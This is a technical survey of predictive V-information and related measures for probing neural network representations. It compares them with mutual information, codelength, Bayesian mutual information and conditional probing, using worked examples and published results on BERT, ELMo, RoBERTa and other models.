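Mutual information sets no limit on the computation a predictor can use, so every layer that keeps its inputs distinct has the same amount of it. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) add a limit in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* by fixing the set of allowed predictors in advance. They call their measure predictive V-information, and later papers often call it usable information.

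### V-entropy and V-information

Let V be a family of predictors, such as all linear probes. Each predictor f turns a representation r into a probability distribution over the labels, f[r]. It also has a distribution f[∅] for the case in which it gets no representation. The V-entropies are the lowest average losses that predictors in V can reach without and with the representation:

H_V(Y) = inf E[−log₂ f[∅](y)]

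H_V(Y | R) = inf E[−log₂ f[r](y)]

The infimum, inf, runs over all predictors f in V. (It replaces a minimum because a probe may be able to approach the lowest loss without ever reaching it.) V-information is the difference:

I_V(R → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | R)

A linear probe can output the true label frequencies, so for this family H_V(Y) is the ordinary entropy H(Y). Splitting the cross-entropy into its two parts then gives

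I_V(R → Y) = I(Y; R) − inf E[KL(p(· | r) ‖ f[r])]

Pimentel and colleagues treated the KL term as an error that a better probe should remove. V-information includes the smallest KL term that V allows, so it excludes information that no predictor in V can extract.

Suppose a representation consists of two random bits, and the label is 1 if the bits differ and 0 otherwise. The bits determine the label, so the mutual information is 1 bit. But neither bit alone is related to the label, and the best linear probe gives both labels a probability of 50%. The V-information for linear probes is therefore zero. For MLPs with a few hidden units it is 1 bit, because such a network can compute whether the bits differ. If a later layer stores the label as a single number, a linear probe can read it, and the linear V-information rises to 1 bit.

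Xu and colleagues place one condition on V, which they call optional ignorance. If a predictor in V outputs some distribution P, then V must also contain a predictor that outputs P for every representation and also when no representation is given. A linear probe does this when its weight matrix W is zero and its constants b are chosen to give P.

Optional ignorance guarantees that V-information is never negative, because any prediction available without the vector must also be available with it. Suppose V violated this condition and had only one way of using the vector for "love", a probe that is right 90% of the time but always gives its choice a probability of 99.99%. The probe's loss is 1.33 bits. If V also allowed a prediction of 50% for each label, but only without the vector, the loss without it would be 1 bit and the V-information would be −0.33 bits.

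### Computation can create usable information

By the data-processing inequality, no computation on a representation can increase its mutual information with a label. V-information does not obey this inequality. Xu and colleagues show why with a message encrypted by RSA, a scheme in which the encryption key is public. With unlimited computation, anyone who knows this key can recover the plain text, so the encrypted and plain texts have the same mutual information with any label, such as the topic of the message. Now let V be a family of realistic text classifiers. They can predict the topic from the plain text but learn almost nothing from the encrypted one. With R for the encrypted text and t for decryption,

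I_V(t(R) → Y) > I_V(R → Y) ≈ 0

The usual argument for the data processing inequality is that any predictor that uses c(R) can be turned into one that uses R by computing c first. If V contains every function, it contains this combined predictor. The argument can fail for a smaller family, which may not contain it. For example, a decryption program followed by a linear probe is not a linear probe.

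The inequality still holds for any function c where applying c and then a predictor from V gives another predictor in V. For example, a linear map followed by a linear probe is a linear probe, so rotating or stretching the vectors cannot increase their linear V-information, though a nonlinear layer can.

Unlike mutual information, V-information also depends on direction. If a function is quick to compute but hard to invert, and V contains only fast predictors, the input has much more V-information about the output than the output has about the input.

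Xu and colleagues tested V-information on 20-frame videos of two moving digits. When the digits followed fixed rules, every pair of frames had the same mutual information, so it could not be used to recover the order of the frames. With an image-predicting neural network as V, V-information could be used to recover the order of frames fewer than nine steps apart.

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to reasoning. A mathematics problem with a unique answer determines that answer, so training cannot add Shannon information about it but can make it easier to compute. Two checkpoints of the same language model each solved 3.5% of a set of synthetic arithmetic problems. After the same reinforcement learning, their best runs reached 8.5% and 55%. The paper uses V-information to explain what training may change, but does not measure V-information.

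### Mutual information and R² as special cases

If V contains every function, the best predictor is the true conditional distribution p(y | r). The KL term is then zero, and V-information equals mutual information.

A very restricted family leads to a familiar statistic. Let Y be a number, such as the size of an object in a picture, and let every predictor in V output a normal distribution with variance ½ whose mean is a linear function of the representation. The loss in nats is the squared error plus a constant. The V-entropy without the representation is therefore the variance of Y plus that constant, and the V-entropy with it is the variance left over after linear regression plus the same constant. Subtracting gives

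I_V(R → Y) = R² · Var(Y) nats

where R² is the fraction of the variance that the regression explains. Anyone who reports the R² of a linear probe is thus reporting a rescaled V-information.

This example also shows that V-information can exceed mutual information. If R² is 0.5 and Y has a variance of 1 when measured in metres, the V-information is 0.5 nats. In centimetres, the variance is 10,000 and the V-information is 5,000 nats. If both variables are normally distributed, their mutual information is 0.35 nats in either unit. V-information is guaranteed not to exceed mutual information only if V can express the true distribution of Y, as ordinary probes for a fixed set of labels can.

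### Estimating V-information from samples

Researchers can estimate V-information by replacing both averages over the true distribution with averages over n sampled pairs. Xu and colleagues prove a limit on the error. If the log-probabilities from predictors in V always lie between −B and B, then with probability at least 1 − 2δ,

|estimate − I_V(R → Y)| ≤ 4 C_n(V) + 2B √(2 ln(1/δ) / n)

C_n(V) is the Rademacher complexity of the family. It measures how closely log-probabilities from V can match random plus and minus signs assigned to the n examples. For most common families it shrinks as 1/√n, as the second term does, so quadrupling the data halves the bound on the error.

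The guarantee depends on limiting V. An unlimited family includes a lookup table that stores the label of every vector in the sample. Vectors of real numbers almost never repeat, so the table would have zero loss on the sample even if someone had shuffled the labels. The estimate would then equal the entropy of the labels in the sample, whatever the true relationship between vectors and labels. A small family cannot fit random labels on a large sample, so its loss on the sample must be close to its loss on new data.

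Xu and colleagues work out the bound for linear predictors of a normal distribution's mean, with limits on the weights and on the lengths of the vectors. The bound does not include the number of dimensions. If representations and targets have length at most 1, the error is, with 95% probability, at most 0.35 nats for 10,000 examples and 0.035 nats for a million. The V-information in this setting cannot exceed 0.5 nats, so the bound for 10,000 examples is almost useless. An ordinary linear probe without a limit on its weights does not meet the theorem's conditions, because it can give a label a probability arbitrarily close to zero.

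Researchers train a probe on one set of examples and measure its loss on another. The trained probe may not be the best one in V, so this estimate of V-information is on average too low. Frey and Ethayarajh (2026), in *Mecha-nudges for Machines*, point out that training is not guaranteed to find the best predictor in a family as large as language models. They compared Etsy product listings from before and after the release of ChatGPT. The listings' usable information about whether an AI agent would select the product rose by 0.143 bits, over 40% of the largest possible increase. If their predictor trained better on the newer listings, some of that increase would come from the training instead of the text.

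### Limits on time

V limits which functions a predictor can compute, but not how long it takes to find the best one. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* criticises V-entropy on this point, because its value may come from a predictor that would take an infinite amount of data or computation to train. The paper instead proposes a single limit on time, T, which in practice covers both training and prediction. Among all programs P that run within the limit, one chooses the program that minimises

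|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

where |P| is the length of the program in bits and X is the whole dataset. The length of the chosen program is the epiplexity of the data, the amount of structure that an observer with this much time can learn. The second term is the time-bounded entropy, the part that remains unpredictable. For labels given representations, this amounts to a two-part code with a time limit.

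As with V-information, computation can increase these quantities. A pseudorandom generator turns a short string of k random bits into a longer one of n bits, and no fast program can distinguish its output from true randomness. The output has a Shannon entropy of only k bits. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* proves that, for observers limited to polynomial time, the output's time-bounded entropy (the amount of apparent randomness) is nearly n bits, and its epiplexity (the amount of structure the observer can learn) is close to a constant.

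In one experiment, language models learned to predict the result of applying a fixed rule 48 times to a row of 64 black and white cells. The first row determines the last, so the conditional entropy is zero for every rule. The models soon predicted the result perfectly for rule 15 but made no progress on rule 30. For rule 54, their loss kept falling slowly, and the measured epiplexity was high. V-entropy would not show how much the models had to learn to reach their final loss, because it measures only the unpredictability that remains for the best predictor in V. In probing, the part of the online code's length attributed to the model serves a similar purpose to epiplexity.

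### A reader with limited knowledge

V-information assumes that the best predictor in V is known. The Bayesian mutual information of Pimentel and Cotterell limits the reader's knowledge instead. After m labelled examples, their reader updates the prior over the probe's weights θ by Bayes' rule and averages the predictions of all possible weights:

p_m(y | r) = ∫ p(y | r, θ) p(θ | m examples) dθ

Averaging −log₂ p_m(y | r) over new examples gives H_m(Y | R), and Bayesian mutual information is the reduction from H_m(Y), the loss without the representation. Splitting both losses into an entropy and a KL divergence gives

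I_m(R → Y) = I(Y; R) + KL(p(y) ‖ p_m(y)) − E[KL(p(· | r) ‖ p_m(· | r))]

The representation makes predictions worse if the reader's mistaken beliefs about how to use it add more bits of loss than the representation removes. Pimentel and Cotterell give an example with two independent variables whose values are equally common. The reader wrongly expects the variables to match. If each variable has two values, the reader gives the matching label a probability of 2/3 and the other 1/3. Each label is correct half the time, so the average loss is 1.085 bits. Without the representation, the reader would give each label 1/2 and lose 1 bit. The Bayesian mutual information is therefore −0.085 bits.

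In ordinary information theory, conditioning never increases average uncertainty, because the true probabilities are known. V-information cannot be negative either, because the best predictor can ignore a useless representation. But a Bayesian reader must predict before knowing whether the representation is useful, so using it can make the predictions worse.

The amount of data determines how far the reader's beliefs are from the truth. If the prior gives the same predictions with and without the representation, the measure starts at zero. Pimentel and Cotterell prove that, under standard statistical conditions, the measure approaches V-information as m grows, even if the probe family does not contain the true distribution. Here V contains every function to which the prior gives some probability.

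One study computed learning curves for part-of-speech tagging and for labelling grammatical relations in English, Basque, Marathi and Turkish, training probes on 50 dataset sizes that ranged from one example to the whole corpus. It compared random vectors, one for each word type, with fastText vectors, which are trained but also ignore context. Both identify the word, so they have the same mutual information with the tag. With few training examples, the probes extracted far less information from the random vectors than from fastText. The gap slowly narrowed as the training data grew, most clearly in English.

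With very few examples of English grammatical relations, fastText's Bayesian mutual information was positive, while BERT's was negative because of overfitting. Part of that overfitting may come from Pimentel and Cotterell's use of only the most probable set of weights instead of an average over all of them. This approximation tends to make a probe overconfident when data are scarce.

### Comparison with codelength

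The measures place different limits on the reader and respond differently to more labelled data:

| Measure | Limit on the reader | Effect of more labelled data |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | None | None |
| V-information | Family V | None |
| Bayesian mutual information | Prior and m examples | Approaches V-information |
| Codelength | Learning method and n examples | Grows without limit |

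Codelength is the area under a learning curve, Bayesian mutual information depends on the curve's height at one point, and V-information depends on the height the curve eventually reaches.

Pimentel and Cotterell consider their measure better for probing because it approaches a finite value. Codelength grows with every label, and so does its surplus above the labels' entropy, because a probe with continuous weights can always become a little more precise. However, if the probe eventually finds the best function in V, the codelength per label also approaches a finite value, H_V(Y | R), and the saving per label approaches V-information. The surplus description length of Whitney and colleagues also stays finite if their target loss is higher than the lowest loss the probe can reach.

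*Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) describes V-information and codelength as complementary. V-information does not measure how many examples a probe needs, and computing a codelength also requires choosing a family of probes.

### The choice of V

The main objection to V-information is that its value depends on a family that the researcher chooses. Pimentel and Cotterell call it arbitrary to study only what a linear probe can find. The choice can even reverse a ranking. Compare the two-bit representation with a noisy copy of the label that is correct 90% of the time:

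| Representation | V-information, linear probes (bits) | V-information, MLPs (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Two bits that differ when the label is 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Noisy copy of the label | 0.531 | 0.531 |

The noisy copy is better for linear probes and the two bits are better for MLPs.

Xu and colleagues found that the choice of predictor family also matters for hiding information. They trained representations of personal data to keep one family of neural networks from predicting a sensitive attribute, such as gender. On three datasets, the representations usually protected the attribute against that family, but other families could extract more information about it.

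Hewitt and colleagues reply that choosing V means stating a hypothesis about how the information is laid out. If a representation has high V-information about part of speech when V is the set of linear probes, the tags correspond to directions in the vector space. An earlier study proposed that the distance between two words in a sentence's grammatical tree appears as a squared distance between their vectors after a linear map. Later studies replaced this with other geometric hypotheses, each corresponding to a different V. Mutual information cannot distinguish such layouts, so Hewitt and colleagues conclude that estimating it is not the goal of probing.

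This answers the objection of arbitrariness only if the researcher has a reason for choosing the predictive family V. Hewitt and colleagues advise choosing the form of V for reasons outside the theory. If a researcher tries several families and reports the one with the clearest result, the choice of V is as easy to manipulate as the probe settings that codelength was meant to make less important.

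### Comparing two representations

Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, use the dependence on V to define similarity between representations, treating two as equivalent for a task if neither adds usable information about the label to the other. To test this, they "stitch" two networks together by running the first up to representation R₁, training a map from R₁ to the second network's representation R₂, and letting the rest of the second network make the prediction. They prove that if V consists of the rest of the second network with and without the allowed maps, any increase in loss over the original second network equals the usable information that R₂ adds to R₁.

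Stitching often works better in one direction than the other. A layer can discard information, so there may be a map from its input to its output but none back. Almudévar and Ortega therefore stitch in both directions and use the lower score.

They also measured how well a map can reconstruct one representation from the other, using R². They tested three families of maps on 12,459 pairs of layers from 58 image networks. Affine maps, which are linear maps plus a constant, gave the highest similarity, followed by rotations with scaling and then by rotations alone. Each family contains the next, so this order is mathematically guaranteed and mainly confirms that the fitting procedure worked.

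Centered kernel alignment (CKA) and representational similarity analysis (RSA) are popular scores for comparing two representations. CKA compares the similarities between inputs in each representation, while RSA compares the rankings of distances between inputs. Rotating a representation or scaling it uniformly changes neither score. In fully connected networks, both scores closely tracked the reconstruction score for rotations with scaling, with R² values of 0.937 for CKA and 0.912 for RSA. Choosing CKA is therefore close to implicitly choosing rotations with scaling as V. Almudévar and Ortega call the scores empirical proxies, not exact estimators. They studied only image networks trained with labels, so it is unknown whether the relationship also holds for language models.

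### Usable information and used information

Like the other measures, V-information does not depend on the later layers of the network, so a probe may be able to use information that the network does not.

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) removed properties from BERT's last layer and measured how well the model still predicted words. Before removal, BERT predicted 94% of the words correctly. To remove a property, they trained a linear classifier for it, removed the directions the classifier used, and repeated this until a new classifier did barely better than always giving the most common label. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

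| Property | Probe accuracy (%) | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal (%) | Word accuracy after random removal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named entity | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
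| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

A linear probe on BERT's vectors found the start of a phrase with 85.1% accuracy, compared with 59.3% for always giving the more common answer. Removing this information did not make word prediction worse. Across the six properties, probe accuracy was almost unrelated to the effect of removal on word prediction, though six is too few for a reliable correlation. The result for grammatical relations is also hard to interpret, because removing 738 random dimensions of the 768 in BERT's vectors was nearly as harmful as removing the relations. In these tests BERT could see the word it was predicting. When Elazar and colleagues masked the word, removing the phrase boundaries lowered accuracy by 0.8 and 1.5 points, so BERT may use them to some extent in that setting.

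Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, studied a network trained to count shapes in an image and found mismatches in both directions between what probes could decode and what the network used. They copied the vector for one shape from an image with a different count and checked whether the network's answer changed. In the final layers, linear probes could read the total count from a shape's vector with over 90% accuracy, but copying the vector had no effect. In the middle layers, copying it could change the answer, although the probes read the count poorly. The final-layer result is a clear case of usable information that the network does not use. The middle-layer result is weaker evidence of a mismatch, because a nonlinear probe, or one trained on more than the 750 images used, might have found the count there too.

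Removal experiments can also wrongly suggest that a network does not use some information. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, shows that removing only the direction a probe has found often leaves the information in place. If a vector stores the label twice, as (y, y), and the probe reads the first copy, removing that copy gives (0, y), and a new probe can read the label from the second. In every case Jiang checked, a new probe recovered the original accuracy after such a removal.

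In a pretrained model fine-tuned to track whether a sequence contained an odd or even number of ones, removing one direction lowered accuracy by 0.02%. Removing directions until no linear probe could read the answer eliminated almost all of the model's accuracy. This method still relies on linear probes, so it would remove nothing in the two-bit example, even though a later nonlinear layer could compute the label from the two bits.

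## Information beyond a baseline

A probe on multilingual BERT, a version of BERT trained on text in about a hundred languages, leaves 0.23 bits of uncertainty about the part of speech of an English word. The tags have an entropy of 3.61 bits, so the representation provides about 3.38 bits, or 94% of the total. But a probe given only the word, without its sentence, already recovers 3.22 bits. A number of bits is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many a simpler source provides.

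Researchers measure what a representation encodes beyond a baseline in two ways. They subtract the information available in the baseline from the information available in the representation, or they give the probe both and measure how much the representation adds. The two methods can give very different answers.

### Control functions and gain

The figures for English come from Pimentel and colleagues, who build their baselines with control functions. A control function c removes some information from a representation R to produce a baseline representation B = c(R). To remove context, the function first identifies the word that the vector belongs to, which is possible in principle if no two inputs share a vector. It then looks up a vector for that word that is the same in every sentence. In practice, researchers can skip the first step because they can read the word in the text.

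Pimentel and colleagues use two main look-up tables. One holds fastText vectors, trained separately for each language. The other, which they call one-hot, starts with a random vector for each word and adjusts it while the probe trains. The gain is the difference in mutual information between the representation and the baseline:

gain = I(Y; R) − I(Y; B) = H(Y | B) − H(Y | R)

Because B is a function of R, the data-processing inequality guarantees that the gain is never negative. The gain also equals a conditional mutual information, the average reduction in uncertainty about the label from learning R when B is already known:

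I(Y; R | B) = H(Y | B) − H(Y | B, R)

R determines B, so H(Y | B, R) equals H(Y | R), and the right-hand side is the gain. When the baseline is word identity, the gain is the information about the tag that the representation holds beyond what the word itself provides.

To estimate the gain, one trains a probe q₁ on R and a separate probe q₂ on B, and subtracts their cross-entropies. The label entropy H(Y) cancels, so nobody has to estimate it. The KL divergences of the two probes, KL_R and KL_B, generally do not cancel:

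H_q₂(Y | B) − H_q₁(Y | R) = gain + KL_B − KL_R

For a single representation, a bad probe can only make the estimated mutual information too low. The estimated gain over a baseline can be too low for the same reason, but it can also be too high if the probe on the baseline is poor. The largest estimate of the gain is therefore not necessarily the best, and tuning one probe more carefully than the other will shift the result. Pimentel and colleagues selected both probes in the same way.

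### Multilingual BERT in eleven languages

They applied the method to multilingual BERT in eleven languages. The part-of-speech columns in the table show the tags' entropy, each probe's cross-entropy, and the gain over fastText. The last column shows the gain for dependency labels, which name the grammatical relation between a word and the word it depends on. All values are in bits, and the gains are calculated from unrounded numbers.

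| Language | H(Y) | Left given BERT | Left given fastText | Part-of-speech gain | Dependency gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basque | 3.17 | 0.36 | 0.29 | −0.06 | 0.13 |
| Czech | 3.33 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.17 |
| English | 3.61 | 0.23 | 0.39 | 0.16 | 0.55 |
| Finnish | 3.17 | 0.25 | 0.19 | −0.06 | 0.10 |
| Indonesian | 3.24 | 0.38 | 0.35 | −0.03 | 0.36 |
| Korean | 3.04 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.27 | 0.36 |
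| Marathi | 3.17 | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.14 | 0.26 |
| Tamil | 3.15 | 0.58 | 0.47 | −0.11 | 0.06 |
| Telugu | 2.73 | 0.42 | 0.42 | −0.00 | 0.23 |
| Turkish | 3.03 | 0.36 | 0.23 | −0.13 | 0.05 |
| Urdu | 3.23 | 0.32 | 0.41 | 0.09 | 0.30 |

The estimated information about part of speech is higher for BERT than for fastText in only five languages, and the largest gain, in Korean, is 9% of the tags' entropy. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that words are not very ambiguous in their part of speech, so tagging is a poor test of what a contextual representation adds.

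A word's dependency label depends more on the sentence. "Love" is the subject in "love is blind" and the object in "greed can blind love". To predict the label, the probe receives the vectors for the word and the word it depends on. BERT's gain over fastText is positive in all eleven languages and largest in English, at 0.55 bits, or 12% of the labels' entropy. Pimentel and colleagues describe this as a modest improvement over a simple baseline. The gain is small as a share of the labels' entropy, but larger as a share of the uncertainty the baseline leaves, since the fastText probe leaves only 1.00 bit in English and BERT removes 55% of it.

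### Why some gains are negative

Six of the part-of-speech gains are negative, though Telugu's rounds to zero. The true gain cannot be negative, so in these languages the probe on BERT must fit its data worse than the probe on fastText. In Turkish the estimate is −0.13 bits. Since the true gain and KL_B are both at least zero, KL_R must be at least 0.13 bits, apart from sampling error. More than a third of the BERT probe's 0.36-bit loss is therefore due to the probe's poor fit.

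Pimentel and colleagues attribute the negative gains to finite training data, because a probe on BERT has to learn to recover the word from its vector. The amount of data can't be the whole explanation, since Marathi has a gain of 0.14 bits with only 2,997 training words, while Finnish has a gain of −0.06 bits with 162,584. It may also matter that each fastText model covers one language, while BERT uses one network for many.

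The positive gains also contain probe error. Pimentel and colleagues tried another baseline, random vectors that stay fixed during training. In English, BERT's estimated gain is 0.16 bits over fastText, 0.41 over one-hot vectors and 0.48 over random ones. All three kinds of vector identify the word, so the true gain over each is the same, and the differences between the estimates come from the probes. A one-hot or random vector is no help in classifying a word that was absent from the training data, while a fastText vector resembles the vectors of similar words. In Tamil, the estimated gain ranges from −0.11 to 0.99 bits depending on which vectors are the baseline.

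The published numbers still give a rough range for the true gain in English. The fastText probe shows that H(Y | B) is at most 0.39 bits, so the gain cannot exceed 0.39 bits. Counting how often each word has each tag in the annotated text gives an entropy of 0.26 bits per word, an estimate that tends to be too low because a word that occurs once always looks unambiguous. With BERT, at most 0.23 bits of uncertainty remain, so the gain should be at least about 0.26 − 0.23 = 0.03 bits. The estimate of 0.16 bits lies within this range, but the data do not narrow the range much further.

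### Conditional probing

The equality between gain and conditional mutual information depends on the probe being able to compute B from R, which a limited probe may not be able to do. A linear probe can easily identify the word from layer 0, the embedding layer, but may fail on a deep layer that stores the same information in a more complicated form. Subtracting the baseline then penalises the deep layer for any information about the word that has become hard to extract, even if the layer also contains new information about the sentence.

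Hewitt and colleagues propose conditional probing to avoid this. They train one probe on [B; R], the two vectors placed end to end, and another on [B; 0], where a vector of zeros replaces the representation. They then subtract the second probe's performance from the first's. The zeros only keep the input the same size, so any other constant would work. Because both probes receive the baseline, the difference doesn't rise when the representation repeats baseline information or fall when the representation lacks it.

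If performance is the negative cross-entropy, the result estimates conditional V-information, the conditional form of the information that predictors in the family V can use:

I_V(R → Y | B) = H_V(Y | B) − H_V(Y | B, R)

Subtraction instead estimates

I_V(R → Y) − I_V(B → Y) = H_V(Y | B) − H_V(Y | R)

The two formulas differ only in their last term, so subtracting the lower from the upper leaves H_V(Y | R) − H_V(Y | B, R). This difference is I_V(B → Y | R), the information that the baseline adds to the representation. If the probe is unlimited and the baseline is computed from R, the difference is zero and both methods give the gain. For a limited probe, the difference can be large.

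Like ordinary V-information, conditional V-information is never negative if predictors in V can ignore an input. A linear probe can ignore R, but an MLP with a frozen, random first layer cannot, because that layer mixes B and R before they reach the trainable weights.

This guarantee applies only to the best predictor in V. A trained probe on [B; R] has twice as many useful inputs as a probe on B and can overfit when labels are scarce, so an estimate may still be negative. In conditional probing, such negative values are estimation errors, whereas Pimentel and Cotterell treat them as a real property of a reader with little data.

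The baseline can be a property of the text, such as its sentiment, instead of another layer of the network. *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (2021) applies the measure to potentially offensive words in a hate-speech dataset, with BERT models as V. These words provide 0.490 bits about the label on their own and 0.482 bits beyond what the text's sentiment (positive, negative or neutral) provides, so almost none of their predictive power overlaps with sentiment.

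### Two bits and their XOR

Simple examples show how much subtraction and conditioning can differ. Griffith and Koch (2012) use several such examples in *Quantifying synergistic mutual information* to distinguish the ways two variables can carry information about a third.

Suppose the label Y consists of two independent fair bits, so its entropy is 2 bits. The baseline B reveals one of the bits and the representation R reveals the other. A probe given only B is left with 1 bit of uncertainty about Y, and a probe given both B and R is left with none. Conditional probing therefore gives 1 − 0 = 1 bit of information in R beyond the baseline, and a linear probe is enough to find it. Subtraction gives 1 − 1 = 0, because B and R each provide 1 bit about Y, so a researcher who used it would wrongly conclude that R adds nothing to the baseline.

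Hewitt and colleagues describe a representation that encodes a word's part of speech only when the word alone does not determine it. Most English words are unambiguous, so this representation would score lower than a plain word vector, and subtracting the word vector's score would give a negative result. Conditioning on the word vector would show that the representation contains exactly the information the word vector lacks.

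In the earlier XOR example, the label Y is 1 when two bits differ. If one bit is in B and the other is in R, neither alone is related to Y, so subtraction gives 0 − 0 = 0. Conditioning uses both bits together, so, as before, it gives 1 bit if V includes nonlinear probes and 0 if V contains only linear ones.

*Quantifying unique information* (2013) decomposes the total information that two variables have about a third into shared information, information unique to each variable, and synergistic information that is available only from both together. In these terms,

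subtraction = unique to R − unique to B

conditioning = unique to R + synergistic

Both exclude the shared part. The table shows this for the two examples and for a case in which B, R and the label are all the same bit.

| Example | Shared | Unique to R | Unique to B | Synergistic | Subtraction | Conditioning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two copies of the label | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One bit of the label each | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
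| Label is the XOR | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 (nonlinear probe) |

Subtraction gives zero in all three cases, although R adds nothing for the copies and a full bit in the other two. Conditioning separates the copies from the other two cases but does not distinguish unique from synergistic information. In the XOR example, it assigns R 1 bit of information about the label, even though R alone is independent of the label. Researchers do not agree on how to measure synergy in more complex cases, and Griffith and Koch show that one earlier measure gives a bit of synergy even when each variable reveals its own bit of the label.

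When probes are limited to a family V, conditional V-information can be positive even if the representation R only reorganises information already in the baseline B. Suppose B holds two independent fair bits, and Y and R are both their XOR. The conditional mutual information I(Y; R | B) is zero, because B determines Y, but the conditional V-information for linear probes is 1 bit. A positive result can therefore mean that the representation contains information from outside the baseline, such as the rest of the sentence, or that the network has made information in the baseline easier to use.

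### The layers of ELMo and RoBERTa

Hewitt and colleagues used conditional probing to test Hewitt and Liang's suggestion that word identity explains the difference between ELMo's layers 1 and 2 on part of speech. They took layer 0 as the baseline and trained linear probes for five properties. The results are in bits, with layer 1 first in each cell.

| Property | Subtraction, layers 1 / 2 | Conditioning, layers 1 / 2 |
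|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, 17 tags | 0.20 / 0.16 | 0.22 / 0.20 |
| Part of speech, fine-grained tags | 0.20 / 0.16 | 0.21 / 0.20 |
| Dependency label | 0.99 / 0.81 | 1.00 / 0.87 |
| Named entity | 0.24 / 0.23 | 0.25 / 0.24 |
| Sentiment | 0.18 / 0.13 | 0.17 / 0.13 |

For part of speech with 17 tags, the advantage of layer 1 shrinks from 0.04 to 0.02 bits, so half of the apparent loss between the layers was information that layer 0 also provides. Word identity therefore explains only part of the difference. The method of comparison hardly matters for named entities and sentiment.

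In theory, conditioning never gives a lower value than subtraction, because the two differ by the information that the baseline adds, which cannot be negative. But for sentiment on layer 1, conditioning gives 0.17 bits and subtraction gives 0.18. Estimation errors of about 0.01 bits therefore occur, and the smallest differences in the table may be due to chance.

The effect is clearer in RoBERTa, a transformer similar to BERT, with twelve layers above its embedding layer. These are the results for the 17 tags, in bits.

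| RoBERTa layer | Left given the layer | Left given the layer and layer 0 | Subtraction | Conditioning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.145 | 0.141 | 0.191 | 0.194 |
| 4 | 0.117 | 0.109 | 0.219 | 0.226 |
| 8 | 0.129 | 0.108 | 0.207 | 0.227 |
| 12 | 0.161 | 0.116 | 0.175 | 0.219 |

Measured by subtracting the baseline, usable information about part of speech peaks at layer 4 and falls by 0.044 bits by layer 12. The drop is only 0.007 bits when measured by conditioning on the baseline instead. Information that the word alone reveals about its tag accounts for most of the decline in the upper layers, while information from the context stays easy to extract.

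Hewitt and colleagues also trained probes on layer 0 concatenated with itself, which should change nothing. The uncertainty about the 17 tags fell from 0.336 to 0.335 bits. The difference between a fall of 0.044 and one of 0.007 is far larger than that, so variation between training runs is unlikely to explain it.

The results differ for the other properties. Between layers 4 and 12, usable information about dependency labels falls by 0.119 bits with subtraction and 0.089 with conditioning, while information about named entities falls by 0.024 and 0.021 bits. Information about sentiment peaks at layer 7 and then falls by more than 0.11 bits with either method. These properties depend less on the individual word, so a deep layer loses little information about them by making the word harder to read.

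Newer models show a compatible pattern. In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2025) probed 25 language models for a word's lexeme ("walk" for "walked") and its inflection, such as past tense. In English, linear probes identified the lexeme with 80 to 100% accuracy in the early layers and did worse in later layers. Their accuracy on inflection stayed near 90 to 100% throughout. Li and Subramani note that there are far more lexemes than inflections, so part of the contrast may come from a difference in task difficulty. They also used control tasks instead of conditioning, so their results support the explanation for RoBERTa but don't test it directly.

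### Emphasis in a large language model

Comparison with the embedding layer is still a common way to isolate the contribution of context. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Language models represent more about emphasis than they can tell you*, used it to test whether language models encode which words a reader will stress. They used English audiobook recordings in which software had assigned each word one of three levels of emphasis based on its pitch, energy and duration, but they gave the probes only the text.

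A linear probe on the best layer of Qwen3.8 27B, an open-weight language model, was 66.7% accurate. The same probe on the embedding layer reached 62.9%, and always predicting a word's most frequent level reached 62.0%. Context therefore adds about four points, and almost all the remaining accuracy comes from the word itself.

That difference depends heavily on the probe family. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis also trained a recurrent network that reads the whole sentence's vectors in both directions. It was 67.8% accurate on the model's contextual layer, 66.5% on the embedding layer and 66.6% on random word vectors. The network can combine neighbouring words itself, so it gains little from a representation that has already combined them. If V includes predictors that process context, subtracting a baseline without context no longer isolates what the language model contributes.

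They also compared different occurrences of the same word, which holds word identity constant without adding a baseline vector to the probe. For each of 948 words that were emphasised in some sentences but not in others, they computed how often the probe gave an emphasised occurrence a higher probability of emphasis than an unemphasised one. Guessing would give 50%. The linear probe was right 69% of the time on the contextual layer and 52% on the embedding layer. This is more direct evidence of contextual information than the difference in overall accuracy, most of which comes from words that need no context.

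The text does not fully determine how someone will read it aloud, which limits how far accuracy could rise above 66.7%. When two people read the same text, their emphasis matched on only 63.8% of words. If the readers are independent draws from the same distribution, the best possible accuracy from text alone is between 63.8% and 79.9%. A baseline shows how much of a score needs no contextual representation, but judging the rest also requires knowing the highest possible score.

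### Adding a ceiling

Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, builds this upper limit into conditional probing. The floor is what a chosen baseline can predict, and the ceiling is what the network's full input can predict. Garg calls the difference between them the headroom. For a numerical label, Garg measures the conditional gain as the increase in R² from adding R to B, and divides this increase by the headroom:

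share of headroom = (R² of [B; R] − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Garg trained transformers to combine the results of several simulated studies of the same effect. Each study comes with a result and its sampling variance, but the true effects also differ between studies by a hidden amount. The network has to infer this amount to weight the studies correctly. The label is the logarithm of the studies' total weight, and the baseline is their sampling variances.

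Garg then tested the largest network on data with much more sampling noise. With linear probes, the conditional gain in R² fell from 0.58 to 0.31. The headroom also fell, from 0.62 to 0.33, because the noisier studies contain less information about the hidden variation. The share of the headroom was 0.95 in both cases, so the smaller gain does not indicate a much worse representation.

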